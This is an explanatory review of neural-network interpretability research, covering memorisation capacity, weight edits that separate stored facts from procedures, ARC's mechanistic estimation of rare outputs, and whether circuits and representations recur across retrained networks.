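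The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all point in the same direction, but typically to only about 0.1 if their directions are random. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless something rules out the errors lining up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but that made the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem would probably be much worse in a large model than in a network with a single layer.

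### The length of a network and the length of its explanation

Each of these transformers has 8,320 weights, and a list of them describes the network completely. Deriving the network's accuracy from these weights takes 140 trillion operations without any understanding of the mechanism. Some understanding reduces this to 34 million operations, although the list of weights stays the same length.

Lillicrap and Kording worry that incompressible knowledge makes a network's description long, but a long description does not imply a long argument about what the network does. If a network has memorised the sports of 1,500 athletes, 1,500 runs can confirm that it recalls them all, however the weights store them, though those runs would not show what it does with other names. A procedure can need far fewer weights and still apply to more inputs than anyone could test. So a network's procedures, rather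 than its memorised facts, may make its behaviour hard to establish, unless someone can explain how those procedures work.

Proofs like these can also test whether an explanation survives retraining. The reasoning holds for any weights in the same architecture, so only the calculation has to be repeated for a new network. If the new network uses another method, the calculation still gives a valid guarantee, but probably a weak one. Gross and colleagues applied their strategies to all 151 networks and to 604 others that took different numbers of inputs. Nobody has shown that this works for a realistic language model, and a different architecture would need new reasoning.

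### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, is trying to develop such estimates. It aims to predict how often a network will do something, especially something rare and dangerous.

People usually estimate the probability of an output by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often the output occurs. This works badly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has a probability of 10^-18, and estimating it by sampling would take around 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate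 the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if given a suitable explanation of the network. The conjecture allows the explanation to be about as long as the list of weights, but requires it to work for many randomly chosen versions of the question, so that it can't simply contain the answer.

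ARC expects that a full explanation of a neural network will generally be too complicated for humans to understand, and wants an algorithm to use it instead. This avoids Segerie's objection that people might not understand even a short description, but it gives up much of what people usually want from interpretability, such as learning which procedure a model uses.

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating such a network's average output without running it on any input. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and more complicated correlations layer by layer. For a given accuracy and depth, it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons,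 it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. It also sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware. It also performs less well on deeper networks. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced 1,000 new networks that were four times deeper.

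Trained networks are a much harder problem. In a wide random network, the activations roughly follow a bell curve, and the method only has to track small departures from it. Training can make specific, more complicated departures matter. ARC hopes to keep an explanation up to date by revising it after every training step. If this worked, the explanation would not need to survive further training unchanged. But in 2025 ARC reported only partial progress, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

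ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these that ARC analysed has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. ARC worked through six regions of possible inputs and deduced from the weights that this network should fail about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a deeper network an explanation like this would be much longer than the list of weights.

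ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, which it studied using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. It has not managed to explain one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of that network's 16 neurons calculate quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version, and the errors in its approximations grew as it studied more complicated neurons. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does.

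## Experiments that separate stored facts from procedures in the weights

The 432-weight network that ARC could not explain stores no facts about the world, because it only has to compare numbers. A language model has to carry out procedures and also remember facts, such as where people were born. Researchers have measured fairly well how much such a model can remember. It is harder to find out whether they can remove the facts without damaging the procedures.

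### How much a network can memorise

A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have memorised the answer or calculated it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by training networks on random sequences of tokens, which can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to pick one token out of 2,048, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A network that has memorised a sequence gives its tokens high probabilities, and a compression program can use those probabilities to write the sequence in fewer bits. If the compressed version takes 100 bits, the network has memorised the other 604.

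"How much do language models memorize?" describes training transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights on increasingly large sets of sequences. The networks memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Pythia 2.8B could memorise about 10 billion bits, or 1.26 gigabytes, in weights that take up 5.6 gigabytes. This estimate extrapolates from networks less than a hundredth of its size.

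Estimates based on facts are somewhat lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) generated random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the smallest network that got every one right. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 things, they needed a one-layer network with about 321,000 weights, or 2.2 bits per weight. Almost all the weights were in the table that gives each thing its own list of 19 numbers. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because Morris and colleagues give credit for partly memorised sequences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per weight as the plausible range and uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose weights aren't public.

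These figures are ceilings, and a real model may store much less. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary web text, the networks memorised passages until they reached capacity. Given still more text, they memorised less of it and got better at predicting new text, perhaps because a network at capacity has to share information between examples. If so, a larger network trained on the same text could memorise individual examples that a smaller one had to cover with a general rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* raised the opposite possibility, that a larger network might compute what a smaller one can only memorise.

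It can also move without any change in the data. Basareh and colleagues made a third of the facts follow from the others, in the way that "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". A network that learned the rule would have fewer facts to store. The smallest successful networks were narrower than those for purely random facts when the researchers tuned many training settings, but equally wide when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size. So whether a network stores a rule or a list apparently depends partly on training settings unrelated to the facts.

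### A lookup that nobody could explain

Researchers can also locate memorised facts in a network without being able to explain what happens there. In a 2023 study of Pythia 2.8B, a Google DeepMind team tested recall of the sports played by 1,500 athletes, because this seemed close to pure memorisation. Using ablations, they narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which could reliably produce the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name.

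They never found a full mechanism, but they ruled out the idea that the network joins the tokens of a name together in a single step. The last token of a name also weakly predicted the sport, so the task was not entirely memorisation.

The team blamed the lack of meaningful intermediate steps in a lookup, and three years later nobody has a weight-by-weight account of how real language models store facts. A public challenge from 2026 is based on the idea that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to write its weights without training it. Contestants receive a list of random facts, each linking two input tokens to a label, and have to produce weights for a small network with one layer of neurons. They may use any algorithm that embodies an explanation of how the facts are stored, but not gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used in ordinary training.

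The organisers' own attempt gives each label a set of neurons that must all be at zero when that label is correct. For example, "baseball" might have neurons 1, 2 and 3, and "basketball" neurons 3, 4 and 5. For a baseball player, the weights keep neurons 1 to 3 at zero and activate as many of the others as possible. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label it belongs to. "Baseball" therefore scores zero, while neurons 4 and 5 push the score for "basketball" below zero. The method fails if all the neurons of a wrong label also happen to be at zero.

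When 90% accuracy was required, the hand-coded networks stored about a tenth as many facts as trained networks of the same size. As the networks got wider, the number of facts they stored grew at nearly the same rate for both kinds. When every answer had to be right, the hand-coded networks fell further behind as they grew, and at one size they stored 1/27 as many facts. The organisers also tried writing only the input weights by hand and training the output weights, which reduced the gap to a factor of about 3.5.

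They have since begun adapting the fact-storing layers that Dugan, Garcia and colleagues designed. Early results are better than those from their own earlier design but still well below those of trained networks, and they doubt that training would ever find such a design. Trained networks also seem to mark facts with patterns of active neurons instead of silent ones. A hand-coded network could therefore store as many facts as a trained one without explaining how the trained one works. These networks are tiny and learn only random facts, so it is hard to blame the difficulty of explaining them on the amount of data in a large model.

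### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove stored facts without knowing how the weights store them, by looking for weights that only a few inputs depend on. Bushnaq, a co-author, had called stored facts "just a database" in his debate with Segerie.

The loss is the score that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move a small distance in some direction, for example when one weight goes up and another goes down. Near a minimum, a step of size s in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cs². A step of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, but 0.005 if it is 1.

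A memorised passage tends to have high curvature when measured by itself, because a small change to the relevant weights ruins the exact match the network depends on. But different passages depend on different directions. If 1,000 memorised passages each have their own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others, the average curvature in each direction is only 0.1. A direction used by a shared procedure, such as punctuation, might have a curvature of just 1 for every passage, but its average is then also 1, ten times the average for any memorised passage's direction.

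No one can compute the full set of curvatures for a large network, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately. Their edit works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the activations going in and the gradients at the output, which show how changes in the output would affect the loss.
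2. Find the main directions in which the activations vary, and likewise for the gradients. Each direction has a strength.
3. Split the matrix into components. Each one reads the activations along a single input direction and writes its result along a single output direction. Its estimated curvature is the product of the two strengths.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

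The weight matrix is W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is an input direction with strength μⱼ, uᵢ is an output direction with strength λᵢ, and Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ in W. Each component has curvature λᵢμⱼ. If the input strengths are 3 and 1 and the output strengths are 4 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component alone reaches 60% of that total, so the edit removes the other three.

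This procedure doesn't need a list of the memorised passages, although the researchers did use some to decide which layers to edit.

They first tested the method on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorising them, so they knew in advance what it had memorised. After they edited two layers, it reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently also learned a general procedure that worked for the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it.

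They then edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. Given the start of a passage it had memorised, the original model almost always continued it word for word. The edited model did so for 3.4% of passages from the training text and 16.1% of famous quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

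| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

An older method, which learns to suppress a given list of passages, did nearly as well on similar passages but left 60% of the quotations intact. So the curvature edit suppressed memorized text that nobody had singled out for removal. A cruder edit, which keeps the largest components of a matrix without measuring curvature, did this too, reducing recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model and in the image classifier.

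### Why arithmetic suffers along with facts

Arithmetic was the worst affected ability apart from recitation, even though it seems like the purest example of a procedure, since the same rules apply to numbers that the model has never seen together. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a test of multi-step sums, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on a test of logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not".

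In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original, including the correct figures of 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit preserved the model's plan for solving the problem but removed its ability to do the final addition.

Merullo and colleagues give two possible explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, so that some of its arithmetic is stored as data. Or it may calculate the answers using precise machinery that is active only when there are numbers to add. They cite earlier work on both sides: Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models add numbers using trigonometry, a bit like moving the hand of a clock. The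 edit can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it would remove a rarely used procedure as readily as a memorised sum.

The results on factual recall fit the arithmetic result. The edited model did almost as well as before at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Both tasks rely on recalled facts, but text about countries and their cities is much more common. The ranking of facts by frequency was only approximate, and the researchers took it from an older model trained on different text.

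Curvature seems to sort the weights by how widely the model uses them. Memorised passages are at one end, procedures for reading text are at the other, and common facts and rare procedures overlap in between. The order also depends on the text used to measure curvature. If the sample had been mostly sums, the components for arithmetic would presumably have had high curvature and survived. The same might happen if a developer trained the model further on mathematics, even if the model still added in exactly the same way.

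### Splitting the weights into working parts

The curvature edit removes a large group of components without revealing what any of them does. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the weights into parts that each have a specific job. Early versions worked mostly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a complete language model with 67 million weights.

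Each part is a simple matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction, like the components in the curvature edit, but it is learned through training rather than computed from a formula. The parts must add up to the original weights, and any given input should need as few of them as possible. A part that helps the model recall that Paris is the capital of France should make no difference when the input is about cooking.

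A second network predicts which parts the model needs for each input. To test the prediction, the method searches for the most damaging way to remove some or all of the supposedly unnecessary parts. If the model's output changes, the prediction was wrong, and training adjusts both the parts and the second network. Without this search, a part could look unnecessary only because other parts compensated for its loss, like neurons 1 to 3 in the four-neuron network described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues considered the search so important that they doubted circuits that other methods had identified without it.

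Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that the researchers split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 parts, many of which are active in recognisable contexts. One part detects the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and ":(". The researchers rewrote it to output the letter "o", and the model then completed every emoticon as a shocked face, without further training. The side effects were fairly small, though fine-tuning still did better. In "the princess lost her crown", the researchers traced the choice of "her" over "his" to two routes. One carries information that the princess is female, and the other raises the probability of pronouns like "her" after the verb "lost".

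They also found parts, spread across several attention heads, that together bring information from the previous token. Comparing networks head by head could therefore be misleading, because a retrained network might spread the same operation over its heads differently. Someone looking for one previous-token head would then conclude that the operation had disappeared.

The decomposition sorts parts by when the model needs them, but doesn't label them as code or data. There are too few parts for each to hold a single fact if the model has stored anywhere near as much as it could. At 2 bits per weight, 67 million weights could store the sports of over 80 million people. So either this model stores few facts for its size, or many of its parts each help to store a large number of facts, and a single fact can't be removed just by deleting one part. The emoticon edit shows that some parts have a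 clear, general function, but not that the parts used to recall facts are as easy to interpret.

### Connections with no function

The weights that connect features can be misleading even when the list of features is good. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

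The model represents thousands of tokens and features as directions in a running list of only 256 activations. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. Writing along one direction therefore slightly affects many others. Calculating the connection strength between every pair of tokens, positions and features turns the 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections. Many of these are interference, which means they are useless or harmful by-products of the overlap.

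Reading only the model's strongest connections would give a misleading idea of what it had learned. For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The attention heads give their highest score to "ely", and the MLP gives its highest to "ATION". The model still gets the answer right because all these routes also give "E" a fairly high score.

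Turner, Wu and Batson measured how much each connection affects the model's output and removed those that affected it least. Removing 70% of the connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. A connection's raw strength was a much poorer guide to whether it could be removed.

This was not enough to make the network simple. In a random sample of connections, nearly half reduced the loss on average, if only slightly. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would still require an estimated 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of weights in the original model. The researchers think a better choice of features might need far fewer connections, but they have not found one.

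Interference links, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", exist because two directions overlap. They are neither code nor data, since they don't carry out a useful step or record anything in the training text. There is no reason to expect the same two directions to overlap in a network trained from scratch, so an explanation that treats such a link as part of the mechanism is likely to fail in the next network, even if both networks have learned the same things.

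### What a weight edit can establish

The edit to OLMo-2 showed that reciting passages depends on components that most logical reasoning can do without. This supports Bushnaq's view that one can set much of the database aside, at least when the input supplies the facts a task requires. But the edit also damaged arithmetic, which suggests that not everything it removed was data. There was also no natural boundary between what to remove and what to keep, so the researchers chose the 60% cut-off by trying several values and looking for a good balance between less recitation and better general performance. A stricter cut-off might have removed more of the common facts too.

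The separation also works in only one direction. Researchers can remove the fact that an athlete plays a particular sport and leave the model able to read questions about sport. But if they removed the machinery for reading questions, the model could no longer look up the stored fact. Some networks keep facts in a separate memory by design, but in an ordinary transformer an edit always tests a stored fact together with the machinery that retrieves it. When the model stops producing a fact after an edit, the edit may have destroyed the fact or only the model's ability to retrieve it.

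At least some memorized text seems to have survived the edit in OLMo-2. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, the model recited an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have erased the memorized text, and they think more training would probably bring some of it back. An edited model that appears to contain only procedures could therefore start reciting again after further training.

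## Networks trained again from a different random start

Two networks that start with different random weights may still develop the same parts during training. Three hypotheses, each about a different aspect of a network, give reasons to expect this.

### Three hypotheses about what recurs

In *Zoom In* (2020), a study of image classifiers, Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the hypothesis that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". If the strongest form of this were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for those features in each new network. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others again for every network.

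In *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth divides his natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that parts of the world generally affect distant parts only through a fairly small amount of summary information. For example, a passing lorry affects people down the street through its noise, but not through the position of each bolt. The second is that many kinds of learning system end up using some of these summaries. The third is that the summaries match things people recognise, such as lorries.

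A network's activations place some inputs closer together than others, so a photo of a beagle may be near one of a spaniel and far from one of a bridge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that different networks' arrangements converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

Suppose someone trains GPT-2 small again with a new seed. If universality is true, the new network should have name mover heads like those in the old one. If Wentworth is right, it should represent people as distinct things, but a different component could copy names. If Huh and colleagues are right, both networks should represent the same sentences as similar, but they could do so with different circuits. So evidence for one of these hypotheses is only weak evidence for the others.

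Huh and colleagues also expect convergence to increase with scale, for three reasons. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whereas two small ones may learn different approximations to it. They also think larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further. If they are right, explanations of small networks trained on one narrow task should be the least likely to recur.

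### A measuring device for abstractions

Wentworth wanted to test his hypothesis with a device he called a pragmascope, probably a computer program that would take a trained network, perhaps with its training data, and return a list of the summaries the network uses. He compared it to a thermometer, which is useful because one number per object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. The pragmascope's output would have to be just as predictive. Two networks with the same summaries should make equally accurate predictions about the same things on new data, and a network should do badly on questions about a concept that, according to the device, it has not learned.

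He did not know what form the list should take, so he proposed a simpler experiment first:

1. Train two networks with different architectures on the same data until both fit it perfectly.
2. In the first network, find the directions in which moving the weights raises the loss most sharply.
3. For each direction, calculate the small change to the training data that would push the trained weights that way.
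4. Calculate how the same change to the data would move the second network's weights.

If both networks had learned the same things, the second network's weights should also move in its own directions of highest curvature.

In a comment under the post, Wentworth later reported trying this on a simple classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the classifier got wrong, or only just got right, dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he had predicted "just wasn't super relevant". He gave no figures, and a few such images could dominate the measurement even if the hypothesis were true, so this result is weak evidence against it. A success might also have been weak evidence for it because, as another commenter pointed out, two networks that fit the data perfectly must behave very similarly, and that alone could make their curvature similar.

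Wentworth had more success with networks that generate images. When two of them produced roughly the same image, the ways that image could vary were roughly similar in both. He described this as "rough heuristic testing". The test also compares what the networks can produce rather than how they produce it, so it could not distinguish two networks that produce the same images by different methods.

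### Whether representations converge

The tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis are much more systematic. Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten images, the score is 0.3, and the final score is the average over all the images. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

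Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 vision models on a set of photographs and found that models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. Several papers from 2026 question how much these results show.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. A wider model has more activations per input, and some measures give even random activations high scores when there are many activations and few inputs. A deeper model has more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models is more likely to score high by chance.

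To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, repeated the procedure, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data gave. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured agreement partly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When they measured agreement by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs.

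Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle, because nothing is closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. With ten neighbours, agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. It stayed stable only when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

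The most disputed part of the hypothesis, about images and text, matters least for retraining, because a developer who retrains a language model usually replaces it with another language model. Agreement is much higher between models of the same type. In the same large collections, pairs of the same type, such as two language models or two vision models, still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also tested how six language models ordered descriptions of images within a single category, such as one breed of dog. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98, even for models from different families.

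Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the comparisons between images and text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had mixed up two distinctions, one between local and global structure and the other between relations and distances. For each model, the paper built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and then compared which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, which suggested that global structure also converges, if the distances are not required to match.

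Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88% of the shared links only join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found that, for one family of language models, the correction for chance turned a positive trend with size (a correlation of 0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), probably because of how it treats the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

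Researchers also disagree about whether newer models continue the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones, when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, did not. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both groups agree that models of different types remain much less alike than models of the same type.

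Even perfect agreement between networks trained from different seeds would not establish what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger criterion for what fixes a representation's content, the hypothesis risks counting spurious correlations as genuine representation. Networks trained on the same text can learn the same accidental pattern from it. If a researcher labels a feature "formal writing" when it actually tracks long words, the feature might recur in every seed and the label would still be wrong.

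### The same attention pattern in 36 networks

These measures compare arrangements of inputs, so they can't show whether a particular mechanism recurs. Trott looked for one of the simplest mechanisms, attention to the previous token, which an induction head depends on. He examined 36 Pythia networks, with nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). He studied each network at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, mostly from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps.

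He ran ten English stories of about 1,000 words each through every network and gave each attention head h a score for each sentence:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to the previous token. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor. For example, if the shares in a five-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0, they add up to 3.4, so the head's score is 3.4 / 4 = 0.85.

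Trott then tracked the highest-scoring head in each network. In all four sizes, its score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in this score across all networks and checkpoints. The curves for networks of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for networks of different sizes 0.95. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Larger networks developed the pattern a little earlier and more strongly.

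The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter networks, the strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across the four sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other consistency. Someone who had found the head in one network would know roughly when to expect one in the next, but would have to search for its location.

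Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to. A head could attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use. Trott did not test the head's causal role, which would require ablating it in each network and checking whether, for example, the induction heads stopped working. He describes the attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for the function. He also deliberately chose an easy case, since information about the previous token would help almost any network that predicts text.

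A mechanism can recur even while the networks' predictions become less alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds of Pythia at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The seeds' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the networks were learning how common each token is. They then became less alike until step 2,000, as the networks began to use context. Trott's attention pattern appeared in every seed during this same period. After step 2,000, the larger networks' predictions slowly became more alike again, but the smallest networks' predictions ended training about as different from one another as they began.

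After training, agreement between seeds was highest for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, the seeds differed more after training than before. This experiment cannot separate two explanations for the pattern. Function words depend largely on grammar and rare words on particular knowledge, so the networks may have recovered the same code but not the same data. The pattern could also arise because training includes far more examples of frequent words.

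*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found a similar mixture with a broader method. It mapped tokens according to how they affect a network's attention heads and compared the maps for four seeds. The maps had very similar overall shapes but differed in detail, and the researchers did not investigate these differences.

### Two ways to add around a circle

The best-known counterexample to universality comes from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to do this by rotating around a circle. Later that year, Zhong and colleagues described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

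Both methods first place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart. The number 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5).

The "clock" method adds the angles 270° and 150° to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates, so it has to multiply them. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°.

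The "pizza" method averages the two points, which gives (−0.43, −0.25). This point is halfway from the centre of the circle to its edge, at 210°. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 and 1, have averages in the opposite direction, at 30°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, so the answer is again 2. This method needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

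The two methods leave different traces in the network's output. For a possible answer c on this 12-hour circle, the pizza method gives a score of

|cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

The clock method has only the second factor, which is largest when c is the correct answer. The pizza method also has the first factor, which makes it less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. The first factor is 1 for 7 and 7, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4, whose average is exactly at the centre. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles that space the numbers differently, and by working with a prime number of "hours", such as 59, so that no two numbers are exactly opposite.

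Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in transformers with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever their values, so some of the difference comes from the architecture. But they also reported that small changes to the training settings or the starting weights could lead to a different algorithm, and that some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. An explanation can therefore be right about one network and wrong about another that learned the same task from the same data.

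The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the two methods have more in common than this implies. It describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. In one pizza network that added numbers from 0 to 58, a group of neurons responded to numbers about 3.93 apart, so a neuron active for one number was usually also active for the numbers four above and four below it. Other groups used other spacings, and the network's answer was the one that all the groups supported. A clock network showed the same pattern.

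Whether the algorithm recurs therefore depends on how abstractly one describes it. "Both networks combine approximate remainders" is true, but it omits that one of them is less confident about 9 + 5 than about 7 + 7. Zhong and colleagues had checked the pizza method's doubling step only by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained that step as numerical integration, with each neuron contributing a strip of the area under a curve. This more detailed account explains more about the pizza network but is less likely to hold for the next one.

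In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda looked for a pattern across many such tasks by training small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two items of a set into a third. For example, two shuffles of five cards in a row always amount to a single shuffle. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle, and there are several ways to do this for any one group. The researchers found that the networks consistently used such representations, but which ones a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. For modular addition, this is like two networks that both place the numbers on circles but space them differently. This would be an example of weak universality, where networks share an algorithm but encode it differently.

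Stander and colleagues soon disputed the explanation itself. They studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six items, and argued that they sort the shuffles into subsets instead of multiplying matrices. Researchers could inspect every weight of a very small network and still disagreed about its algorithm, so it is hard to be confident that two large networks use the same one.

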